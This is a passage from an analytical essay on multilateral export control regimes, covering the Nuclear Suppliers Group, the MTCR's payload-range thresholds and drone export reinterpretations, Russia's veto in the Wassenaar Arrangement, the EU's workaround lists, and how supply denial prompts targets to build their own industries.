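India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear industries but belong to neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to NTI, when the group's members made full-scope safeguards a condition of their exports in the early 1990s, they called on other suppliers to do the same and offered to try to stop buyers from evading the condition through third countries. Since 2004, all three governments have written much of the group's control list into their own law.

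Israel adopted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls in an export order of 2004. Pakistan passed an export control act that September, some months after A. Q. Khan's confession, and later set up a licensing division in its foreign ministry. It says its control list matches the regimes' lists. India passed its law in 2005, and its promise to observe the guidelines accompanied the exception that members granted it in 2008. Taken literally, these commitments require the three countries to refuse reactors to any country without nuclear weapons that keeps some of its facilities closed to inspectors, although all three keep some of their own closed.

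As with other outsiders' declarations, members don't verify these promises or share their notices of refused sales in return. The promises can still be useful, because a government that has passed an export control law can prosecute someone who sells nuclear technology as A. Q. Khan did. Pakistan had no comprehensive export control act to use against him.

Outsiders also have one binding duty. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, weeks after Khan's confession, and Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for it. The resolution obliges every state to do several things:

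- give no support to non-state actors, such as companies, brokers or terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them;
- make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or traffic in them;
- account for sensitive materials and protect them;
- control exports, transit, transshipment and re-export, as well as the financing and transport that go with them, and punish violations.

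States also report to a committee of the Council, whose mandate now runs to 2032. The resolution addresses the gaps that Khan's network used in Malaysia and Dubai, because the duty applies whether or not a state belongs to a supplier regime. It provides no common control list and leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective". It mainly targets private traffickers, so it would have applied more directly to Tahir than to the North Korean officials who helped Syria.

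The most recent cases mostly involve firms in China, which is a member of the group. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put a China-based company on its list of restricted buyers for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear activities. State Department reports for 2023 and 2024 describe Chinese firms and individuals trying to supply weapons-related technology to programmes in North Korea, Iran and Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials accept that the Chinese government itself has stopped such transfers but complain that it enforces its rules weakly. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that when a government neglects enforcement for twenty years, "over time it becomes a choice".

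## Missiles and drones the Missile Technology Control Regime did not stop

North Korea gave Pakistan missile plans derived from the Soviet Scud missile, apparently in return for centrifuge technology. The seven founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) wanted above all to keep Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union's client states, according to *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. North Korea was already building copies of the Scud when they announced the regime in April 1987.

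### Why the line lies at 500 kg and 300 km

American officials first had to decide whether to treat missiles like fighter aircraft, which governments sold to friendly countries, or like the nuclear warheads they might carry. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States had helped rocket programmes in India, Brazil and Pakistan. It grew warier after South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and India launched its own space rocket. In November 1982 President Reagan made it American policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States began talks with Britain, France, Italy and West Germany the next year, and Canada and Japan joined later.

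A Pentagon working group drafted the limits on 3 June 1983. Karako quotes Richard Speier's history of the negotiations on how the group chose them. A nuclear specialist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, so the group settled on 500 kg. It based the range limit on Korea, the most compact theatre it expected such missiles to reach, where a missile based well behind the front line and aimed well beyond it needed to fly about 300 km. The group also proposed an accuracy test of 10 km, since a 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city does much less damage if it misses by more than that, but the final rules define the most sensitive missiles by payload and range alone.

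These limits define Category I goods, which members have a strong presumption against selling. The MTCR guidelines require a government that makes a rare exception to obtain a binding commitment from the buyer's government and to take responsibility itself for how the buyer uses the item. The guidelines allow no exception for factories, because a factory creates a new supplier.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the looser Category II, whose exports governments judge case by case, includes any complete drone that can fly 300 km, however little it carries. The strong presumption of denial applies again if a government judges that the buyer wants the item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

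The MTCR classifies systems by what they can do, so satellite launchers and large surveillance drones count as missiles. But its guidelines exempt manned aircraft, although a fighter-bomber can carry 500 kg much farther than a Scud. The United States later used that exemption to argue for selling more drones.

### The Scud's route to North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

The Soviet Union supplied Scud missiles to Egypt from the early 1970s, and also to Syria, Libya and Iraq. The Scud can carry a warhead of about a tonne roughly 300 km. Around 1980 Egypt, which had by then broken with Moscow, passed a small number to North Korea. North Korean engineers took them apart, test-fired copies in 1984 and then produced them in quantity. Iran, then at war with Iraq, helped pay for the work. It received about 100 missiles in 1987 and 1988 and fired most of them at Iraqi cities.

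The North Koreans then enlarged the design into the Nodong, which flew in 1993 and had a range of about 1,000 km. Pakistan tested its version, the Ghauri, in April 1998, and Iran tested its own, the Shahab-3, that July. Syria, Libya and Yemen also bought North Korean missiles or parts, and so did Egypt, which had supplied the originals.

The regime's members had little influence over these transfers. The Soviet Union and Egypt had passed on the technology before the regime existed, and neither belonged to it. North Korea had made no promise to anyone about missile exports and had few other goods to sell. When Spanish marines boarded the freighter *So San* in December 2002, they found 15 Scud-type missiles on their way to Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because it found nothing in international law that forbade Yemen to accept the delivery.

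Iran in turn became a supplier, helping the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, to fire Scud-derived missiles at Saudi Arabia. Karako counts Iran's deliveries to Yemen among the largest ballistic missile transfers of the past decade, along with those from North Korea and Iran to Russia. In January 2024 the White House said that Russia had begun firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and that September it said that Iran had also sent Russia short-range missiles. The missiles sent to Russia belong to newer, solid-fuelled families, but both countries had built their missile industries on the Scud.

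Iran is still a small exporter of major arms. SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026) puts its share of world trade at 0.3 per cent for 2021–25, up from 0.1 per cent in the previous five years. Russia took 73 per cent of Iran's 2021–25 exports, Venezuela 17 per cent and the Houthis 9.1 per cent. These figures cover all major arms, so they don't show how many missiles Iran sold.

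Russia has been a member since the 1990s. The guidelines cover members' exports but not their imports, so they allow Russia to import missiles from North Korea, although those imports did break UN sanctions that Russia had voted for. Giving North Korea missile or space technology in return would break the guidelines, and American officials have said they expect Russia to do so. In *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, Wilson and Swope (2025) call Russia a very "notional" member and suggest that the others either work by consensus without it or form a new group.

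Karako concludes that "the game may be up" when the former targets of controls become suppliers. That is too strong for the period before about 2010, when the regime still made it hard for other states to build long-range missiles, but it fits the present better. Since the late 1980s, a state willing to deal with Iran or North Korea has been able to get a missile of Scud quality, so a member's refusal to sell has long done very little to stop such a buyer.

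### China's pledges without membership

In 1988 American officials learned that China had sold Saudi Arabia several dozen DF-3 missiles, which can fly more than 2,000 km. The missiles far exceeded the Category I threshold, but China had made no commitment to the regime. American officials then turned their attention to the M-11, a smaller missile that China was supplying to Pakistan.

China disputed whether the M-11 came under the rules, because it carried about 800 kg for a little under 300 km. The United States answered that a missile with that performance would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload. Because a missile can trade payload for range, a limit that uses both has to apply to every combination the missile can achieve, not only the one the seller advertises.

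The United States imposed sanctions on Chinese firms in 1991 and lifted them after China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. In May 1993 American officials said that China was breaking this promise, and by the end of August Washington had imposed new penalties, according to newspaper reports listed in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020). The United States lifted these penalties after October 1994, when China accepted the American reading of "inherent capability" and promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that met it. In 2000 China pledged not to help any country develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and in 2002 it published its own export regulations and control list. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not agree to admit it.

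The pledges seem to have changed what China sold more than whom it sold to. From the late 1990s, American complaints were mostly about parts and materials rather than complete missiles. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, called Chinese entities the major source of missile-related equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. Parts are easier to disguise than missiles, and the Chinese government can more plausibly deny knowing about their sale. Each pledge followed American sanctions or an offer to lift them, which suggests that China cared more about access to American technology than about the regime's approval.

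China also has its own export controls. On 19 October 2026 it announced new licensing thresholds for some drones, autopilots and engines, and eased the procedures for some products now in wide civilian use. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the measures would help China meet its non-proliferation commitments (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The controls took effect on 18 November. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that they apply to parts Russia uses in its Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, and that Ukraine welcomed them. Their effect on Russia depends on how many licences China grants. A producer outside the regime can evidently restrict its exports when it wants to, but the regime's members have no say in when it does so.

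### What the regime helped to stop

The Condor II was a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. Argentina did the development work, Iraq provided much of the money, and West European firms supplied equipment and engineers. The partners wanted a two-stage missile that could carry about 500 kg for 1,000 km, well beyond anything they could make from a Scud. The MTCR's new controls made it harder to buy parts in Europe, and the United States pressed all the governments involved. Egypt withdrew at the end of the decade. Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s, gave up the hardware and joined the regime in 1993.

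The regime was partly responsible for the end of the Condor program, because the missile's builders needed Western parts and could not have bought equivalents from North Korea. But Argentina was also short of money, and President Carlos Menem was aligning the country with the United States, a shift that also led it to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government with different priorities might have continued the program more slowly.

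Karako credits the regime with stemming or rolling back programmes "from Iraq to South Africa to Brazil". Iraq is his weakest example, because UN inspectors destroyed most of its missiles after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. South Africa and Brazil are better examples, since both gave up their military missile plans and joined the regime. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a panel discussion, Karako adds that the 2004 agreement on which missiles Libya could keep relied on the regime's limits. Members also pressed Russia to withhold cryogenic rocket engine technology from India, which delayed India's space programme.

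Karako's essay names nine governments whose missile or rocket activity drew attention before 1987: Brazil, Egypt, India, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Brazil, Iraq, Libya and South Africa later gave up their programmes or had to cut them back. India and South Korea built long-range missiles and are now MTCR members. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which are not among the nine, went on to build missiles that far exceed the Category I line, and two of them became suppliers. On this rough count, with Argentina included, five programmes ended or shrank while these three grew.

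The missile programmes that ended had mostly depended on firms in member countries, and the governments running them wanted something from Washington. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan could supply one another or buy from China. The regime was effective against states that needed Western parts, and fewer states now need them.

Karako writes that in 1987 the Scud was the only complete ballistic missile above the MTCR's Category I threshold that had spread widely. SIPRI (2026) reports that producers now make and export missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, and that the MTCR covers only part of the threat. One reason is that accurate weapons don't need heavy payloads. A crude missile needs a nuclear warhead to make up for missing its target by kilometres, but a drone that hits within metres can destroy a transformer or a radar with a small charge. The Shahed's warhead weighs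 about 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I payload.

### Who sells armed drones

Large armed drones were rare when the regime's founders wrote its rules. By the 2010s many governments wanted the American MQ-9 Reaper, which falls in Category I, but the United States rarely sold it. The Congressional Research Service names only France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all members of the regime, as buyers of American Category I drones.

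After repeated American refusals, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq bought Chinese drones, according to the Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, an article by two former Pentagon officials. Some of them also arranged to manufacture drones with China. Press and expert reports name both China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of Category I drones, though an Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that his government needed no policy on the subject because it neither made nor exported them.

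Estimates differ on which country leads the drone export market. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which put Türkiye first, followed by China, the United States, Iran and Israel. SIPRI's figures for 2022–25, reported by Dimitratos (2026) on the Greek defence site Onalert, give the United States and Iran together 86 per cent of military drone exports. Most of the American drones went to Ukraine and most of the Iranian ones to Russia, according to Udinmwen (2026). The rankings probably measure different things. Türkiye would rank high by number of deals because it has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to many governments, while the war in Ukraine dominates any count of volume.

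The United States complains that the regime's rules held back American firms while outsiders sold freely. This describes China fairly well, though China had promised to follow the guidelines. Türkiye, however, is a full member. Israel is not a member but adheres to the guidelines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Both countries could build up drone exports partly because many of their drones fall below the Category I payload threshold. Türkiye's TB2 carries about 150 kg, so a member may approve its sale case by case.

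### Three new American readings of the rules

The United States first tried to change the regime's rules. It presented a paper on drones at the 2017 plenary, and in March 2018 it formally proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, while keeping cruise missiles in Category I. American diplomats argued for the change at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, and revised the proposal several times. Any of the 35 members could block it, and Ford wrote that some had done so by stalling. He hinted at Russia without naming it.

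On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration applied the proposal on its own. Ford argued on legal grounds that a government can overcome a presumption, just as a court presumes a defendant innocent but may still convict. By his reasoning, a member may decide that a particular drone poses too little danger to justify a refusal. He also relied on the guidelines' statement that the decision to sell remains each government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

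Ford is right that the guidelines do not ban Category I sales. But they allow them only on rare occasions, and a decision made in advance for every drone below a certain speed does not seem to fit that description. A court that presumed one class of defendants guilty would not be applying the rule Ford describes. Wilson and Swope make a better case for the change. They say the United States had turned the presumption of denial into a flat refusal, even for close allies, and that no other country read it so strictly.

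Two more changes followed in 2025. President Biden signed a memorandum on 3 January, and the second Trump administration announced its own drone policy in September.

| Date | Goods affected | New American treatment | What stayed restricted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Drones with a top speed below 800 km/h | Category II, case by case | Cruise missiles, faster large drones and factories | Ford |
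| January 2025 | Missiles, drones and space launchers for certain partners with strong export controls | More flexible case-by-case review | Factories, and sales to other countries | Wilson and Swope; CSIS |
| September 2025 | Drones | Reviewed like manned fighter aircraft under general arms-sales policy | Missiles | Congressional Research Service; CSIS |

In the early 1980s, American officials decided that missiles were more like warheads than like aircraft, and the regime's list grouped large drones with missiles. The September 2025 policy instead treats large drones as aircraft. It is harder to reconcile with the regime's text than the 2020 policy was, because the guidelines exempt only manned aircraft and the list names reconnaissance drones.

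Stone and Catchpole report in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring, a sale that could form part of a $142 billion arms deal. Washington had already approved eight of the newer MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites an unnamed official who told Reuters that the policy would put American drone sellers ahead of their Turkish and Chinese rivals.

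The Commerce Department went further with a rule, effective 13 August 2026, that eased controls on drones and components. It did so partly because buyers could now get comparable items around the world, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. Desktop computers were released from COCOM's controls in 1989 for the same reason.

### Whether restraint handed over the market

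Supporters of the change say that refusing to sell did not reduce the number of drones in the world. Karako argues that it spurred the drone and missile industries of Türkiye, South Korea and Israel and let China into the market, and that China attaches none of the conditions on use that American sellers do. On this view, the United States now loses sales and influence over how buyers behave because of the regime. In the refusal model, p has fallen so far for armed drones that a sale with conditions does less harm than a Chinese sale without them.

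The argument is strongest for the Gulf states, which bought Chinese drones after the United States refused to sell them American ones. It also applies in part to Türkiye, which tried for years to buy armed American drones before its own firms built one. Israel is a poor example, since it was flying drones over Lebanon in 1982, before the regime existed. South Korea's missile industry grew up under a separate agreement with the United States, which limited the range of Korean missiles to 180 km in 1979, 300 km in 1997 and 800 km in 2012. The limit became harder to justify as North Korea's missiles improved, and the two governments abolished the agreement in 2021.

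Karako also says that Ukraine was flying Turkish drones rather than American ones in February 2022 because of the regime's restrictions. This is doubtful because the Turkish TB2 carries a small payload, and American firms could have offered Ukraine a drone of similar size under the looser Category II rules. By then Washington had also stopped treating slow large drones as Category I. In September 2025 the United States was still not giving or selling large drones to Ukraine, which Reuters attributed to fear of losing advanced technology to the enemy. Ukraine nevertheless received most American drone exports in 2022–25, so most of that trade was presumably in smaller models.

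Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center also argued in 2020 that the market was moving towards smaller drones that the Category I rules do not cover, and that the new U.S. policy would not win back customers lost to China or Israel (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The Saudi request suggests she was partly wrong, because at least one large customer still wanted a Reaper. Senator Bob Menendez objected to the buyers because he expected the policy to send deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had killed civilians in air strikes in Yemen.

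The danger the regime exists to prevent, a drone delivering a nuclear or chemical weapon, has had less influence on the debate. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. If they are right, selling a Reaper does harm mostly through its use in conventional war and the precedent the sale sets.

Vann Van Diepen, the former State Department official who criticised China's lax enforcement, has worried most about precedent. He argues that if the United States claims discretion to arm its friends, it becomes harder to object when other governments arm theirs. Space launchers particularly concern him because the old policy treated them and ballistic missiles alike, which Western governments used to oppose the launchers of Iran and North Korea. The memorandum of January 2025 allows help for some space programmes in countries outside the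 regime, so he argues that a rival could now offer missile technology to its own partners and call it space cooperation (Flatoff 2025, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*).

It is too soon to say whether other members will copy Washington. Iran and North Korea were selling missiles long before 2020 and needed no precedent. Within the United States, however, Van Diepen's February 2018 warning that loosening the rules for drones might legitimise a later decision to loosen them for conventionally armed missiles has come true. Biden's memorandum loosened the missile rules for selected partners seven years later. Karako now wants a presumption in favour of selling long-range missiles to close allies and helping them build missile factories, the one transfer that the guidelines rule out completely. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members and several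 other allies, and in July the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Congress to give the United States more control over its own arms sales under the regime.

Nobody in this debate proposes selling missiles to Iran or North Korea. Karako would keep the regime's technical list and its consultations about refused sales for use against hostile states, and Wilson and Swope would not ease the rules for any country that might pass the technology on. New suppliers have led Washington to relax its limits on sales to friendly governments, where the expected harm was always lower. It still refuses the buyers the regime was set up to stop, but they now have other sources. Close allies can also pass technology on. Israel reportedly gave Taiwan the American designs used for the Ching Feng missile, which Taiwan tested in 1978.

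## Wassenaar: consensus rules and a blocked control list

The United States reinterpreted the missile regime's rules after other members blocked its proposal to loosen them. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, many members have wanted to control more goods since 2022, including quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, but Russia has kept those goods off the common list.

### What members promise

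Wassenaar's members undertake to control everything on a munitions list and a dual-use list, and they report both sales and refusals to one another. Twice a year, each government reports how many of the more sensitive dual-use items it has licensed and to which countries, along with the tanks, warships, missiles and other major weapons it has delivered to non-members. Under the founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), every decision to sell or refuse is the "sole responsibility" of the government that makes it.

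Wassenaar's members aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere, and they declare that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". COCOM's members had agreed on which countries to deny, and each could veto the others' most sensitive sales. A Wassenaar member that makes a sale another member has refused only has to report it afterwards.

Members disagree on how firmly the dual-use list binds them. In a footnote, Russia and Ukraine call it a "reference list" that helps governments select goods to control. France took the same position until 2009. Russia therefore has a say over every entry but keeps some freedom over whether to apply it.

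### Why the founders took in Russia

COCOM's 17 members decided in November 1993 to replace it. They first brought in six countries that had cooperated with COCOM from outside, including Sweden and Switzerland. In September 1995 they admitted Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, which had all been targets of COCOM's embargo. Members suspended the new regime's first plenary, in April 1996, because they could not agree on everything. They finished the founding text that July, by which time there were 33 members.

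In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis draws on his experience of creating such regimes and gives mainly political reasons for this "big tent". NATO was expanding, and the United States wanted to draw Russia and the former Warsaw Pact states into security cooperation with the West. It offered Russia other benefits alongside membership. Lewis writes that some details never became public, but he compares these bargains to American cooperation with Russia in space, which brought Russia income and kept its engineers from working for Iran or China. Governments also disagreed about the new arrangement's purpose. The Europeans wanted fewer controls after the Cold War, while the United States wanted to keep the ones it had.

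The refusal model gives another reason for admitting Russia, which made a wide range of weapons and had its own customers. If it had stayed outside, it would have been the obvious supplier for any buyer the members turned away. As a member, it at least had to report its deliveries.

Admitting Russia gave it a veto over both the control list and new members, and the veto is permanent because the founding text has no procedure for expelling anyone. This probably mattered little while Russia wanted Western trade, but after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, many of the governments that needed its consent were arming Ukraine. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Russia has reasons to stay because it values the status of membership and the power to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

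### From expert group to plenary

A government that wants to control quantum computers has to draft an entry that a customs officer can apply, with measurable limits such as how many qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) the machine has and how often its operations fail. If the entry is too broad, firms will need licences for harmless laboratory equipment, and if it is too narrow, it will miss machines that matter.

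The draft then goes to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member governments review the lists. The Netherlands currently chairs the group. The plenary, which normally meets once a year in December, takes the final decision. One government's objection can end the proposal at either stage, and the others cannot outvote it or appeal. They can only revise the draft and try again the next year, or control the item on their own. Discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell at which stage Russia objected to a particular entry or what reason it gave.

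Even uncontested proposals move slowly. Adding a technology can take up to three years, and entries that members approved in December 2024 did not reach the EU's common list until November 2025. A machine that was state of the art when a government drafted the entry may be ordinary by the time exporters need a licence for it.

### The record since 2022

Russia's veto added to an existing backlog. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the plenary in late 2022 was the first since 2019 because the pandemic had prevented meetings. Members have since failed to adopt several major proposals, according to a June 2026 analysis by SIPRI. They did discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation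 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour, which made it difficult to reach agreement.

Members can still maintain the existing list. At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 they revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) does not mention any blocked proposal. Nearly all the changes it describes concern technologies that have been in industrial use for years, so Russia had little reason to object.

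Admissions have also stalled. The 2025 plenary admitted no new members and only "reviewed the progress" of membership applications. China applied in the 2000s, but according to SIPRI, members were worried about its export record and China gradually lost interest.

The United States, which proposed the arrangement, has also reduced its involvement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. South Korea is chairing the 2026 plenary, due in Vienna in December. Members had announced no outcome by 5 December.

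### Matching national lists

Governments that could not change the common list have added controls to their national lists. Between February and September 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each introduced controls on quantum computing, advanced semiconductors or the equipment for making them. These are plurilateral controls, meaning matching national controls that some like-minded states adopt without a decision of the full regime. Norway followed in October, and its government said that such controls depend on as many countries as possible introducing the same ones, to avoid circumvention.

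The American rule of 6 September 2024 gave other governments a reason to adopt matching controls. It covers 24 technologies and lets American firms export a controlled item without an individual licence to a country that controls the same item. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified at the start, though not all of them for every technology. A government that adopts a matching control makes its firms apply for licences to sell elsewhere, but its industry gets American goods with less paperwork. A government that rejects the American terms loses only its own exemption, whereas one that rejects a Wassenaar entry blocks it for everyone.

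Matching lists lack some of what the full regime provides. Wassenaar members must report refusals only for items on the common list, although they may volunteer more. If France refuses to license a quantum computer, it has no duty under the arrangement to tell Japan, and a Japanese firm could fill the order without either government noticing. Separate lists can also drift apart as each government updates its own. CSIS points out that the American exemption works only if Washington and its partners know which companies make the technology. If a capable producer appears in a country they have overlooked, the controls will miss it.

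### The European Union's list

Separate national lists cause particular trouble inside the EU, whose 27 member states share a single market and a common dual-use list but license their own exports. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that a member state can add items to a national list, and that others may choose to require licences for the same items. More than half of the member states have additional controls. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the European Commission sees a risk of "forum shopping". A company can move a machine freely from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there.

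The Commission could not simply add the blocked items to the common list, because EU law lets it amend that list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the supplier regimes or under treaties. In January 2024 it proposed a way to use this power for items that some members of a regime had blocked and others supported, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*. EU ministers took up the idea that May. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the Commission's top trade official, welcomed their commitment to work on writing into EU law the controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia".

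On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, after the European Parliament and the member states' ministers had two months to object. It adds controls on quantum computers, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, advanced computing chips and some 3D-printing machines. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026) identifies these as the first controls in the EU regulation that the relevant regime had not agreed unanimously.

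An exporter that loses a sale could challenge the legal argument in court. Wassenaar's members decide everything by consensus, so a promise among EU governments is arguably not a commitment they accepted as Wassenaar members. One of the 27 EU states, Cyprus, does not belong to the arrangement. However, Wassenaar leaves every government free to control items that are not on its list, and the EU regulation refers to commitments that states have accepted, without requiring that the items already be on the regime's list.

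The Commission used the method again in its 2026 update, which includes further commitments that member states accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The new entries cover more types of advanced chip, as well as equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns. They took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). In July the Commission had asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

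The EU has in effect replaced a consensus of 42 governments with one of 27. The Commission relied on the agreement of all the member states, so one reluctant government could probably have stopped the update. Under the new entries, a Dutch or German company needs a licence to export a listed chipmaking machine to any country outside the EU, but its own government still decides whether to grant it, and the list does not require it to refuse a Chinese buyer.

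### Expelling Russia, or starting again

American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" in January 2024. One version would remove Russia, which would take a unanimous decision, including Russia's own vote. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, expects others to oppose it too, and writes in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four".

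The other version is a new group without Russia. Many countries' laws use the Wassenaar lists, so governments would have to keep the old arrangement running or rewrite those laws. European governments are also wary of a group that China would see as aimed at it, because they fear for their trade and investment there. Lewis thinks a new regime must address a problem that all its members want to solve, and he does not think preserving America's technological lead is one. He would start with a small group of states that make the technologies and share political principles. He does not expect them to give Washington another veto like the one it had in COCOM.

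Reinsch prefers a separate "mini-regime" for each technology, made up only of the countries that produce it. The United States did roughly this when it secured Dutch and Japanese controls on chip equipment. This suits a technology with three or four producers, because they can agree quickly and still cover the whole supply. It gets harder to sustain as production spreads, because each newcomer must either join, which slows agreement, or stay out, which gives buyers an alternative. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven governments and faced the same choice.

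The trade scholar Robert Rogowsky goes further and proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" of the G7 countries, with common lists and shared licensing data. The shared data would let each government see what its partners had refused, which matching national lists alone does not do. But Rogowsky finds the G7 countries' controls hard to align because their governments have different economic interests and legal powers. SIPRI reports that proposals to replace the regimes have gained little support.

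### The case for keeping the common list

György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, defended the arrangement in August 2026 at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty. In his *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), he called the control lists "a global standard" and "a public good" that any country may use, and said that the secretariat does outreach to 45 non-members. His description of the lists is reasonable. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted similar lists. A company that sells in many countries can classify a product once, and a government with little expertise can copy entries that specialists have already debated.

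SIPRI adds that the meetings produce results even when the plenary does not. The national and EU controls on quantum computers and chip equipment grew out of discussions at Wassenaar. Members can therefore still use the Experts Group to draft controls that they adopt elsewhere, as long as they keep sending specialists to it.

The common list will become less useful the longer the newest technologies stay off it. A government that copies it today gets detailed entries for lasers and ceramic composites, but not the blocked entries for quantum computers. To control quantum computers, it would have to copy the EU's list or an American one, which it may see as taking sides. SIPRI's analysts defend the regimes partly because their lists apply to every destination alike, and relying on the EU or American lists instead would weaken that standard.

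Removing Russia would not settle the larger question of China, which produces many dual-use goods and has made no commitments to Wassenaar's members. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) argued that regimes concerned with non-proliferation and conventional weapons are too narrow to deal with China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military industries. American chip controls are meant to slow China, but Wassenaar's founding text rules out targeting any country. Even without Russia, members could agree only that chipmaking tools need a licence, and each would still decide for itself what to sell to China.

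SIPRI suggests that members could review China's pending applications in the hope that China would bring its export controls closer to the common standard. China's government says it values the regimes, and its membership might help with conventional arms, since it would have to report its deliveries. But membership would probably hurt chip controls, because China is the main buyer that the American controls are meant to stop, and as a member it could veto any new entry on chipmaking equipment.

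## How denial prompts the target to build its own supply

A buyer refused by a supplier regime may become the new producer that weakens the regime. As Levine and Smith noted of the arms trade, a refusal gives the buyer more reason to make the item itself. Once it can, later refusals no longer stop it from getting the item.

A local firm struggles to win its first order while a foreign competitor keeps selling. Suppose an imported component costs 100 and the local version costs 200, but the local firm's costs fall by a fifth each time its total output doubles. After four doublings it could make the component for about 82. It never reaches that output, because no customer will pay 200 while the import is on sale. A cut-off forces customers to buy the local version, and their orders help the firm bring its costs down. It also gives the state a reason to pay, since its leaders have now seen a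 foreign government stop their factories. But a cut-off may also take away foreign machines, parts and engineers, which slows the firm's learning. Much of the argument over export controls is about which effect is larger.

### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

In the mid-18th century Britain and France had cotton industries of similar size. Britain then mechanised spinning, and by 1790 it had about 18,000 spinning jennies to France's 900. British law banned the export of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French state sent industrial spies and subsidised British mechanics who came to France, but French spinners still could not compete with imported British yarn.

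Napoleon closed the Continent to British goods in 1806, hoping to weaken Britain. The blockade was effective along the Channel but less so in the south, where smugglers brought goods in through Spain and the Mediterranean. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to measure how protection affected French spinners. She calculated the cheapest open route from London to each part of the French Empire before and during the wars. The average route lengthened from the equivalent of 379 km overland to 1,055 km, with much larger increases in the north than in the south.

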